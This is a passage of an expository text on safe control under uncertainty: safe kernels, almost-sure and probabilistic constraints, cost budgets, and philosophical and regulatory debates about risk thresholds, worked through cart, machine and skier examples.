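The kernel is often smaller than the safe set. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but nothing the driver does will prevent the crash. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes such states in systems without chance, and removes them by repeatedly trimming states and actions. With chance, the procedure becomes:

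1. Take the safe set as the current set.
2. Delete every state in which each action has at least one possible next state outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing more. The remaining states form the safe kernel.
4. In each state of the kernel, list the actions after which every possible next state lies in the kernel. These are the permitted actions.

Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so the algorithm always stops. The states that survive n rounds are those from which some policy can guarantee safety for n more steps. An operator with a fixed horizon of N steps therefore needs only N rounds, with a separate list of permitted actions for each number of remaining steps. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2017), in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, write the fixed-horizon version as a recursion that runs backwards from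 the final time T:

V(t, x) = max over actions u, min over disturbances w, of V(t + 1, f(x, u, w))

This applies to safe states x, and the function f gives the next state. V is 0 for unsafe states, and V(T, x) is 1 for every safe x. A value of 1 means that some policy can guarantee safety from x until time T.

For the three-speed machine, the kernel contains "running" and "stopped". Slow is the only permitted speed while the machine is running, because Medium and Fast can both lead to "failed".

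### Why every policy confined to these actions is safe

If the system starts in the kernel and the policy takes only permitted actions, the next state is also in the kernel, whatever the random outcome. The same argument applies at every later step, so the violation probability is zero over any horizon, including an infinite one. This holds however the policy chooses among the permitted actions, even if it randomises, takes the past into account or changes its objective halfway through.

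Conversely, a policy that is safe forever with probability one cannot use any other action in a state it may reach. Let q be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. In a state that the algorithm deletes in the first round, every action leaves the safe set with probability at least q. In a state deleted in the second round, every action has a probability of at least q of either leaving the safe set or reaching a state deleted in the first round. By induction, from a state deleted in round n, any policy leaves the safe set within n steps with probability at least qⁿ.

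A designer can therefore remove all other actions from the model and solve it without a safety constraint. The best policy in the reduced model is also the best policy under the guarantee. The objective can be expected reward, the CVaR of the reward or its worst case, and people who disagree about which to use can work from the same list of actions. If the designer accepts that safety comes before reward, this is the most direct way to require safety without assuming a risk attitude, although the designer still has to decide which transitions are possible.

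No such list exists when the tolerance is positive, because whether a risky action is acceptable depends on the risks the policy takes elsewhere. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) similarly point out in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that a largest set of acceptable starting states exists for requirements that must hold with probability one, but not for quantitative ones.

A policy confined to permitted actions may never complete its task. For example, a robot can stay safe by never moving. Junges and colleagues therefore also require the system to reach a goal state with probability one. This condition needs a separate calculation.

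### A cart on a track

Suppose a cart moves along integer positions, and the safe set is 1 to 9. At each step, the operator pushes it by −1, 0 or 1, and a disturbance then moves it by −1, 0 or 1. Every safe position belongs to the kernel. At position 9, for example, a push of −1 takes the cart to 8, and the disturbance leaves it at 7, 8 or 9.

| Position | Permitted pushes |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0, +1 |
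| 3 to 7 | −1, 0, +1 |
| 8 | −1, 0 |
| 9 | −1 |

There are 19,683 ways to assign one push to each position, and 972 of them use only permitted pushes. All 972 are safe forever, including those that let the cart drift to the edge before pushing it back.

Now suppose disturbances of −2 and +2 can also occur, each with a probability of one in a million. At position 9, even the best push leaves the cart at 8, and a disturbance of +2 then takes it to 10. The algorithm therefore deletes position 9, and it deletes position 1 for the same reason. Position 8 then becomes unsafe too, because even after the best push, a disturbance of +2 takes the cart to the deleted position 9.

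| Rounds completed | Positions remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 |
| 1 | 2 to 8 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 |
| 4 | none |

The kernel is empty, so no policy satisfies the almost-sure guarantee. From position 5, the operator can guarantee three safe steps but not four. However, all 972 old policies stay safe unless a large disturbance occurs. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one large disturbance in 1,000 steps is at most 1,000 × 0.000002 = 0.002, so the violation probability is at most 0.002.

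Some of the old policies do far better than this bound. If the cart starts at 5 and the operator always pushes it towards 5, a violation requires at least four large disturbances in the same direction. There are about 4.1 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose four steps out of 1,000, so the violation probability is below 2 × 4.1 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻²⁴, or less than one in ten trillion. The algorithm rejects both this policy and one that crashes half the time.

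An empty kernel is more informative about an infinite horizon. In a finite model, it means that every policy has at least some fixed positive probability of failing within each block of steps, and therefore fails eventually with probability one. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a related result for systems with continuous states and dynamics, a fixed controller, a closed and bounded safe set, and independent disturbances that can take any value in a known bounded set. In such a system, some starting state has a positive probability, however small, of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region where safety is guaranteed because no possible disturbance can make the system leave it.

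### What is possible matters, but not how probable it is

The kernel for the original cart would be the same whether the disturbance were 0 in 99% of steps or in 1%. Junges and colleagues make the same point about their method, which needs only the graph of possible transitions. Not needing probabilities is a considerable practical advantage, because engineers often know that an event can happen without knowing how often.

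It also makes the kernel easier to learn from data. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, assume that every transition has either probability zero or a probability of at least μ. To find all possible transitions with probability 1 − η, it is enough to sample each combination of state and action N times, where

N ≥ (1/μ) ln(2 × states² × actions / η)

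By comparison, the number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal policy also depends on the desired accuracy and grows with the effective horizon. Detecting transitions is easier than estimating their probabilities.

The advantage disappears when dangerous transitions are rare. The cart has three actions and ten states, counting everything outside the safe set as one state. With η = 0.01 and three equally likely disturbances, 34 samples per combination are enough. When disturbances of ±2 are included, μ is one in a million, and the formula gives about 11 million samples per combination. An engineer who stopped at 34 would almost certainly never see a large disturbance and would conclude that the kernel contains all nine positions.

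A designer can also err by treating too many scenarios as possible. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara studied mosquito control during a 2013 dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia. They looked for the kernel, the set of starting conditions from which spraying could keep the infected share of the population below 0.001% for 60 days, whatever values the infection rates took within a given range. With both rates fixed at the values that fitted the outbreak, about 0.077 and 0.072 per day, the kernel was fairly large. When the rates could vary from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 25, a large part of it disappeared, and doubling the upper limits shrank it further.

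The upper limits in the middle case are about 65 and 350 times the fitted values because each is a product of the extremes of several parameters. The calculation also lets the rates jump from one extreme to the other overnight, which the paper acknowledges makes the kernel smaller. A planner who relied on the fitted values would be too optimistic about the epidemic, but one who relied on the widest range might reject spraying plans that would work under any realistic conditions. Since the method ignores probabilities, the planner cannot use it to judge which of these errors is worse.

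### Continuous states and unbounded noise

If the cart's position can be any real number, the algorithm cannot go through the states one by one. Wu and colleagues instead look for a function v that is negative just outside the safe set and satisfies

v(next state) ≥ γ v(current state)

for every safe state and every possible disturbance, with a fixed γ between 0 and 1. If v is nonnegative now, it is then nonnegative at the next step, so the system never leaves the region where v ≥ 0.

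For the cart, let the pushes and disturbances be any real numbers between −1 and 1, and let the policy push towards 5. The function v(x) = 16 − (x − 5)² works with γ = 0.9. It is zero at the edges 1 and 9. If the cart is more than 1 away from 5, the push cancels the worst disturbance and v does not fall. Otherwise, v is at most 16 now and at least 15 at the next step. The policy therefore keeps the cart safe forever from any starting point between 1 and 9. In general, such a function may cover only part of the kernel, so failing to find one does not prove that no guarantee exists.

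If the noise is Gaussian, the method fails because the algorithm deletes every state in the first round. A Gaussian disturbance has no largest value, so the cart has some chance of landing outside 1 to 9 from any position and after any push. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states that, over long horizons, systems exposed to unbounded disturbances leave a bounded set with probability one. One exception is the example by Cordiano and colleagues, where the shocks could shrink to nothing as the system approached its target. Once the system is at the target, no disturbance can move it away, so the target forms a kernel of its own.

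Many control methods deal with this by assuming that the noise is bounded. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, explain that a bound lets a controller that replans at every step leave enough margin to ensure that its next planning problem has a solution, but they consider the assumption unrealistic in many practical situations. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) reports that existing approaches typically either truncate the Gaussian distribution or relax the problem. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) also bounds the disturbances to ensure that the next planning problem has a solution.

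If the designer of the cart's controller truncates the noise at ±1, the kernel is the interval from 1 to 9, regardless of how large the noise usually is. The table shows how often the true Gaussian noise would exceed that bound.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of exceeding ±1 in one step | Chance of exceeding ±1 at least once in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00000057 | 0.0006 |
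| 0.25 | 0.000063 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | almost 1 |

In all three cases, the designer could prove that the cart is safe with probability one in the truncated model, but for the original model this proves only that the violation probability is at most the figure in the last column. Truncation therefore hides a tolerance for violations, and in the third case the bound is almost uninformative.

One argument for truncation is that the Gaussian distribution is itself only an approximation. No motor delivers unlimited force, and nobody has measured the probability of a gust twenty standard deviations above the average. This argument is good when the bound comes from physics, such as the capacity of a tank or the maximum torque of a motor, but much weaker when the bound is just the most extreme value in the data. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that disturbances with known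 bounds are uncommon in practice, that assuming them makes controllers too conservative, and that potentially unbounded errors arise naturally when a robot estimates its position with standard tools such as Kalman filtering. A designer who truncates should at least report the probability that the bound fails, which turns the claim into an ordinary limit on violation probability.

### When the decision maker cannot see the state

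So far, the decision maker has always known the current state. With partial observation, the decision maker receives only signals about the state, such as sensor readings, and keeps track of a belief, a probability for each state the system may be in. Junges and colleagues use the result that whether a guarantee with probability one is possible depends only on which states have positive probability under the belief. A decision maker who is 99% sure of the cart's position therefore has to take the same precautions as one who is 51% sure, if both consider the same positions possible.

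The algorithm therefore works as before, with sets of possible states in place of single states. It starts with the collection of all sets that contain only safe states. It deletes a set if every action could be followed by a signal after which the set of possible states is not in the collection.

For the cart with disturbances between −1 and 1, suppose the sensor reports only whether the position is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. When it reports 7–9, the operator can still guarantee safety, but only with a push of −1, because a push of 0 could take the cart from 9 to 10. If the operator knew that the cart was at exactly 7, all three pushes would be permitted.

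Remembering earlier readings and pushes allows the operator to use some of these pushes again. If the cart was in 4–6, the operator pushed by 0 and the sensor now reports 7–9, the cart must be at 7, and all three pushes are permitted again. Without any sensor, the set of possible positions grows by one on each side at every step. A cart that starts at 5 could be anywhere from 1 to 9 after four steps, so no push can guarantee safety on the fifth step.

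Gaussian sensor errors cause the same problem as Gaussian disturbances. They make every reading possible in every state, so no reading rules out a state. The sensor therefore doesn't help the operator guarantee safety with probability one, even if its readings are nearly always accurate.

The calculation is also computationally demanding. A model with 30 states has up to 2³⁰ − 1, or about a billion, sets of possible states. Deciding whether a policy can reach the goal while avoiding every unsafe state is EXPTIME-complete, so it requires exponential time in the worst case, and the policy itself may need an exponential amount of memory. Junges and colleagues developed a method that starts from the goal and adds sets from which a solver for logical formulas quickly finds a safe policy. It handled models with billions of sets. Every set it adds is safe, but it may miss other safe sets and therefore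 prohibit useful actions.

Later work reduces computation by doing less in advance. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) stores the safe sets and checks each action only when the planner considers it. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers only the sets the system can reach within a limited number of steps, and works backwards from the last of them. This takes much less computation, but the guarantee extends only as far as the planner looks ahead.

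### Limits on accumulated damage

Under an almost-sure limit on a total cost, whether an action is acceptable depends on how much of the allowance the system has already used. Wachi and colleagues showed that tracking the remaining allowance turns this limit into a constraint at every step. The designer can therefore add the remaining allowance to the state and apply the same algorithm.

Castellano and colleagues did this for damage that occurs in whole units, at most one per step. They calculate the smallest allowance k(s, a) that makes it safe to take action a in state s:

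k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of { d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) }

Here d is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting from k = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the correct values. An action is permitted if k(s, a) is at most the remaining allowance. The maximum is taken only over possible transitions, so k again doesn't depend on how probable each one is.

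In the experiment, going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was, while going right ends the episode. With a damage allowance of 5, the best policy under the almost-sure limit goes left five times and then right, so the damage is exactly 5 in every episode. No policy that depends only on the agent's position can do this, because the position never changes before the episode ends.

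They compared this with a limit c on the expected damage. For that limit, they used a policy that goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step, and its damage varied widely between episodes. For c = 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6 and suffers no damage in about 17% of episodes, more than 5 units in 33%, and 20 or more in 2.6%.

The expected-damage limit permits the wide variation in damage seen in the experiment but does not require it. The variation comes from choosing the memoryless policy. The policy that goes left exactly five times has the same expected damage of 5 and the same expected reward, so an optimiser under the expected limit has no reason to prefer either one. A designer who cares about the worst episode needs the almost-sure limit because the expected limit does not rule out the memoryless policy.

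In a second version of the task, going left causes damage with probability only 0.6. The almost-sure policy still goes left until it has used its damage allowance, so it always earns at least 5 units of reward and often more. The guarantee limits the damage, but only the steps that actually cause damage count against the allowance.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every point in time. When costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, this is stricter than a limit on the final total. A car that runs out of fuel halfway cannot reach a later filling station, even if refuelling there would bring the total back within budget. They show that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and tracks the accumulated cost, whereas limits on expected cost or violation probability typically require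 randomisation.

They also show that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. With two or more budgets, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that respects them all. Their approximation method rounds the costs and may exceed the budget by a small, chosen amount. A designer can prevent this by planning with a smaller budget, but may lose a lot of reward, because the best achievable reward can drop sharply when the budget shrinks slightly. For example, lowering the budget from 5 to 4.99 rules out an action that may cost 5, along with any reward that only this action can earn.

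In some problems, it is enough to check only the next step. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) removes every action that would exceed the remaining resource budget, and assumes that doing nothing is always possible and uses no resources. The policy therefore always has an allowed action. The paper treats dangers such as collisions separately, because they depend on future random transitions. Checking only the next step is not enough for an electric car that may have enough charge to enter a mountain road but not enough to reach the next charging station. The designer has to calculate the charge the car needs for the rest of the trip.

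Recent papers use the remaining allowance in new settings. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) tracks it while a language model generates text, so that the accumulated safety cost stays within a limit with probability one. The method discounts costs and rescales the remaining allowance at each step to account for this. Discounting gives little weight to damage near the end of a long text, as it does to late breakdowns of the machine. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates a separate set of safe states for each level of remaining allowance, and lets the designer choose how to set the initial allowance and update it.

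Tracking an allowance makes a guarantee hard only if the policy also rejects every action whose worst possible cost, including the cost of what must follow, exceeds the remaining allowance. The overview in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) includes Sauté RL, which aims at almost-sure limits, and other methods that track an allowance to limit expected cost, CVaR or exponential risk. For one of these other methods, by Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), the bound on total constraint violation during learning grows roughly as the number of episodes to the power 3/4. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore falls as learning continues, but it does not rule out violations along the way.

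## Setting a tolerance when zero risk cannot be reached

If the safe kernel is empty, as it was for the cart once large disturbances became possible, every policy carries some risk, and the designer has to decide which risks to accept. She can maximise safety and use reward only to choose between equally safe policies. She can fix a tolerance for risk and accept any policy within it. Or she can assign a finite penalty to a violation and maximise expected value.

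These rules give different answers when the three-speed machine is changed slightly. The slow setting now has a failure risk of one in a billion per shift, and the operator can also switch the machine off for a shift, which produces nothing and carries no risk. The table shows the best constant setting for ten shifts under each rule.

| Rule | Setting | Expected output | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
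| Safety first | Off | 0 | 0 |
| Violation probability at most 0.01 | Medium | 29.87 | 0.00996 |
| Price of 100 units per violation | Fast | 47.81 | 0.0956 |
| Price of 1,000 units per violation | Medium | 29.87 | 0.00996 |
| Price of 10,000 units per violation | Slow | 10 | 0.00000001 |

### Safety first and the objection of paralysis

Under the safety-first rule, the operator switches the machine off for every shift, no matter how much Slow would produce. At three shifts a day, a machine running at Slow would last about 900,000 years on average. In the final shift, an operator who maximises expected value would switch off only if she considered a breakdown worse than losing a billion units, which is the output of 100 million ten-shift jobs at Slow.

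Moral philosophers face the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions, rules such as "never kill an innocent person" that hold whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* argues that even an absolutist cannot plausibly forbid every act that might break such a rule. Driving a friend to the airport is permissible even though it could kill a pedestrian. The entry calls a ranking that puts minimising the probability of violations above everything else "implausibly fanatical".

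Huemer (2010) shows in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that the difficulty also arises for goods people want to promote. Suppose producing a great work of art matters more than any amount of lesser benefits, and any chance of producing one counts. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of painting a masterpiece after enough training. All charitable money should then go to art schools, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

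A defender of the safety-first rule can reply that some harms warrant this much caution. For example, a laboratory could reasonably cancel an optional experiment that had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone on Earth. That decision seems right, but giving extinction a large, finite weight also supports it. With eight billion people alive, the experiment would kill eight people in expectation, which is a lot for one result. The example would support absolute priority only if it remained convincing however large the benefit became. Huemer doubts that any evidence favours absolutism over a moderate view on which only extreme circumstances can outweigh rights and justice.

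Some apparent paralysis comes from a badly defined safe set. Switching off a hospital ventilator is the safest option only if the model omits the harm to the patient. Once the model counts that harm as a violation, the rule compares the risks of stopping and running the machine, and may well favour running it. The objection still holds, because the rule gives up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk.

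Over an unlimited horizon, the rule can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the operator has to run the machine indefinitely. Every schedule then eventually leads to a failure with probability one, so all schedules are equally safe by this measure and the choice depends only on reward. If she discounts output by a factor of 0.9 per shift, Fast is worth 45.9 units, Medium 29.7 and Slow 10. The rule therefore selects Fast, the most dangerous speed, even though it puts safety above everything else. A designer can avoid this by setting a finite horizon.

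Samuelson and Yang mention a softer version of the rule, an earlier control method that keeps the probability of safety close to its maximum instead of exactly at it. If the operator may exceed the lowest possible violation probability by one in a million, she can run Slow in all ten shifts but can never use Medium. Someone still has to choose the size of this slack, but some policy always satisfies it because it is measured from the safest available policy. A fixed tolerance of 0.01, by contrast, cannot be met if the safest schedule has a risk of 0.02.

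Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, also defends priority rankings, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he avoids fanaticism by neglecting small enough probabilities. An operator who neglected every risk below one in a million would run Slow. But if she applied this rule to each shift separately, she would neglect the same risk every time, and over a billion shifts the machine would fail with probability 0.63. The main objection to a fixed tolerance is also that small risks add up.

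### Acts that are permissible alone and forbidden together

The best-known form of this objection comes from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). As Lee-Stronach recounts, they consider three ways to extend an absolute prohibition to uncertain cases. Banning every act with a positive probability of violation would forbid everything we do, while banning only acts that are certain to be violations would permit practically everything. The remaining option is to ban acts whose probability of violation is at or above some threshold t.

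In their example, two skiers on separate paths are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The moral theory requires killing a skier who is causing the avalanche deliberately and absolutely forbids killing one who is causing it unknowingly. Each skier is innocent with probability p, independently of the other.

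Let the threshold t be 0.1 and the probability p that each skier is innocent be 0.06. The risk of shooting either skier alone is below the threshold. The probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 0.116, so the risk of shooting both is above it. The theory therefore permits each shot but forbids the pair. Assessing each shot separately would permit both shots. But if a marksman could hit both skiers with a single bullet, that one act would have a risk of 0.116 and be forbidden, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

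The threshold violates a principle that Huemer states. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" are essential. A bomb-disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but would set it off by cutting both. Her case does not violate the principle, because cutting the red wire is appropriate only if she leaves the blue one alone.

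A threshold for each act is structured like a stage-wise chance constraint, and a threshold for the whole sequence is structured like a joint one. Fast, for instance, meets a limit of 0.01 in every shift but not over ten shifts. The counterpart of the single bullet is a factory that merges two shifts into one double shift. Fast then carries a risk of 0.0199 per step and breaks the stage-wise limit, although the machine runs at the same speed for the same number of hours. A stage-wise limit therefore means little unless the designer fixes the length of a step.

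### What a joint limit leaves open

With a joint tolerance of 0.01 over ten shifts, the operator may run Fast in one shift and leave the machine off in the others, but may not run Fast twice. This is consistent with Huemer's principle, because running Fast in the second shift is acceptable only if she has not already used the tolerance, just as cutting the red wire is acceptable only if the blue one is intact. For one machine, one operator and one job, the joint limit seems to fully answer Jackson and Smith.

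Huemer accepts that this answer may look plausible for pairs of acts, but he objects to it for long sequences. Suppose a society absolutely prohibits punishing the innocent, with a threshold t, and convicts a defendant only if the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of t. If t is 0.1, each conviction may carry a risk of nearly 0.0001. After 1,054 convictions at that risk, the probability of having punished at least one innocent person passes 0.1, and the courts would have to stop. In a million convictions, they would expect to punish about a hundred innocent people, even with a standard of proof far stricter than any real court could apply.

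He then asks whose acts count. If every jury's verdicts count towards one total, the standard of proof rises towards certainty as the country holds more trials. If each jury answers only for its own verdicts, the standard depends on who sits on the jury. In his example, each jury may run a total risk of 5% of convicting an innocent person. One jury may therefore convict at a 95% probability of guilt, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

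Engineers face the same choice about what a risk limit should cover. Suppose a factory has a hundred of the original machines, for which Slow carries no risk. If the joint limit of 0.01 applies to each machine over ten shifts, the operator can run all of them at Medium and expect 2,987 units, but the probability that at least one breaks is 0.63. If the limit applies to the whole factory, she can use Medium in only ten of the 1,000 machine-shifts, and expected output falls to about 1,020 units. If the owner splits the factory into two companies, each with its own limit of 0.01, the permitted number of Medium shifts doubles, even though the machines are the same.

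A joint limit therefore removes the contradiction within a chosen horizon and scope, but the difficulty is now in choosing them. This is still an improvement on a stage-wise limit, under which nobody has to say how much total risk is acceptable. An engineer can often defend a boundary on practical grounds, such as one flight, one patient or the service life of one bridge, and other people can see and dispute the choice. Renewing the tolerance after each job raises further questions about consistency over time.

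Lee-Stronach argues that the problem affects only theories that forbid some acts regardless of the alternatives, and that few moral theories are really of this kind. A fixed tolerance is of this kind, because whether a policy passes depends only on its own violation probability. The tolerance can therefore forbid every available policy, or permit a risk that the designer could have removed while giving up almost nothing. The safety-first rule and a penalty on risk avoid both faults because they compare policies with one another.

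### Limits for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold by applying it to individuals. If the prohibition rests on what each person is entitled to object to, the threshold applies to the risk imposed on each skier. Each skier's risk is 0.06 whether the marksman fires one bullet or two, and no one bears the combined risk of 0.116. This also helps to justify courts, since a justice system that is certain to punish some innocent people may still impose only a small risk on any one of them.

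But small risks can also accumulate for one person. A worker who stands beside the same machine for ten shifts bears all ten risks, so a per-person limit still needs a time horizon. Lee-Stronach adds that the defence depends on whom the duty is owed to. The risks stay separate if it is owed to particular people, but they combine again if it is owed to whoever turns out to be the victim.

In Huemer's main counterexample, a soldier in a just war can choose among three tactics. Each would end the war and save many times more lives than it took. The theory forbids exposing anyone to more than a 10% risk of dying as an innocent non-combatant.

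| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person | Probability that an innocent person dies | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all combatants or all non-combatants | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million non-combatants | 0.10 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

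The individual limit forbids only shooting the brother, which is by far the least harmful tactic. Under this limit, a soldier choosing between shooting the brother and destroying a city would have to destroy the city. A joint limit of 0.10 on the death of any innocent person would rule out destroying the city, but bombing the building would still rank above shooting the brother, because the limit does not depend on the number of victims. Individual limits help prevent a designer from concentrating risk on a few people, but the example shows that they cannot be the only limit.

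### Absolute prohibitions with ordinary utilities

Another reply keeps expected utility and drops the threshold as a separate rule. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that orthodox expected utility theory can represent absolutist views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both they and Black (2020), in *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk*, do this by assigning benefits diminishing value with a finite upper bound and assigning a violation a disvalue greater than that bound.

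In the encyclopedia's example, the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. A 5% risk of killing has an expected value of −50, so a large enough rescue can justify it, but no rescue can justify a risk of 10% (100/1,000) or more. Similarly, the machine's owner could hold that no amount of output justifies a guaranteed breakdown and still run Slow. The safety-first rule did not allow that position, which is probably close to what most people mean when they say that safety has priority.

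Accumulation does not entirely disappear. Suppose that saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 10), so that ten lives are worth 50 and twenty are worth 66.7. If each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, one shot has an expected harm of 40 and is worthwhile. Two shots have an expected harm of 80 and are not. The marksman should therefore fire once. This is less strange than before, because under this theory the second shot differs from the first in adding only 16.7 to the value of the rescue.

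But the explanation assumes that the two rescues belong to one calculation. If the marksman starts a fresh calculation for each skier, he shoots both. If someone instead counted a lifetime of rescues together and had already saved 990 lives, worth 99, saving any number of others would add less than 1. She would then refuse a 0.1% risk of killing one innocent person to save a million. The encyclopedia lists extreme risk aversion near the upper bound among the drawbacks of bounded utilities. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the solution he developed with Lazar needs a principled account of whether to evaluate single acts or sequences, and a chapter of his thesis attempts to give one. A utility function therefore needs a specified horizon and scope, just as a joint limit does.

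Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, finds that none of the four leading models of absolutism meets all five conditions he sets for such a model. His proposal, Filtered Maximization, assigns each outcome a "duty value", removes the acts whose expected duty value is too low, and chooses the act with the highest expected value among the rest. In engineering terms, the filter is an expected-cost constraint, which suggests that the same question will arise about whether to filter single actions or whole policies.

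### Putting a price on violation

Huemer's own solution is to give violations a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. Adding up risks then causes no contradiction as long as the benefits also add up. If one shot is worth its risk, a second shot with the same benefit and the same risk is worth it too, and there is no total risk at which the verdict suddenly changes.

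The people who might choose W have different interests and may have different attitudes to risk. The owner of the machine receives the output, while the workers beside it bear the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a government choosing between two programmes. Reducing air pollution would add six months to the average lifespan, spread fairly evenly, while preventing fatal traffic accidents would add three months on average by sparing a few people an early death. A sufficiently risk-averse citizen could reasonably prefer the second. The entry reports that Lara Buchak would evaluate the effects on each person by that person's own attitude to risk, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on behalf of others than those people would be for themselves. The two views can lead to different values of W for the same breakdown.

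Part of what makes an irreversible harm bad is the loss of future output, which is easy to count even though such harms are often said to have no price. Suppose the modified machine has a million shifts ahead of it. A failure now would forfeit about a million units of future output at Slow. Choosing Medium for the present shift would gain 2 units and lose about 1,000 in expectation, so an owner who put no penalty on breakdowns would still choose Slow. A long horizon can thus protect against irreversible failure by itself. Discounting by a factor of 0.9 per shift removes this protection, because the whole future is then worth at most 50 units.

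The choice of utility scale can also lead analysts to undervalue catastrophes. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, argue that expected utility maximisation, as practised at the time, limited the share of utility that a decision maker could sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. It could therefore recommend against avoiding catastrophes even where this would require a fairly small sacrifice. Such a limit can arise, for example, if present conditions have utility 1 and the catastrophe has utility 0, because removing a one-in-a-thousand risk is then worth at most a thousandth of present utility. If the analyst gives the catastrophe a utility of −99 instead, removing the risk is worth up to a tenth. The formula does not determine which figure is right, so an analyst who sets the catastrophe at zero for convenience largely settles the decision by doing so.

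A deeper objection is that nobody can compensate the dead. The encyclopedia describes a dispute among contractualists, who hold that moral rules must be ones that each person could reasonably accept. People routinely take slightly greater risks of death for small benefits, for instance by cycling to a shop to save half an hour. A rule that permits such risks is good for everyone when judged in advance, but afterwards a few people have died so that many others could save time, which is hard to justify to those few. A price seems easiest to defend when those who bear the risk share in the benefit and have some say in setting the price, and much harder when the owner sets it and the neighbours bear the risk.

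### How regulators choose numbers

Aviation and nuclear regulators rely largely on tolerances, which they state per unit of exposure. For large aircraft, US and European certification guidance requires that each catastrophic failure condition have an average probability of the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. A catastrophic condition is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people on board.

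The regulators started from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. This division relies on Boole's inequality, as does Wang and Gros's division of a joint tolerance among time steps. European rules combine a tolerance with a requirement that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

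Suppose that one aircraft flies 75,000 hours in its lifetime, that a worldwide fleet flies 50 million hours a year, and that every condition is exactly at its limit.

| Exposure | Probability of a catastrophe from one condition | From any of a hundred conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One flight hour | 0.000000001 | 0.0000001 |
| One aircraft over its lifetime | 0.000075 | 0.0075 |
| The fleet over one year | 0.049 | 0.993 |

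The fleet would have five such accidents a year on average. If a design merely met every limit, a passenger would rightly see it as extremely safe given their own risk, while a newspaper reader would rightly see it as quite dangerous given the number of accidents across the fleet.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986 that also compare new risks with existing ones. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The commission uses a core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a subsidiary benchmark. A country with a hundred reactors at that level would have a 1% chance of core damage somewhere in a given year and a 33% chance over forty years.

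These derivations partly answer the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. A regulator can explain why the figure is one in a billion and not one in a million, although the explanation relies on the risks people already lived with, which may have been too high. The derivations leave the question of scope open. Both figures limit a rate, so the expected number of accidents doubles when the industry doubles. To keep the yearly total constant, regulators would have to halve the permitted risk per flight hour each time traffic doubled. A manufacturer would then face a stricter standard because other companies had sold more aircraft, just as Huemer's juries did when other courts held more trials.

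## Computing the best policy under a limit on violation probability

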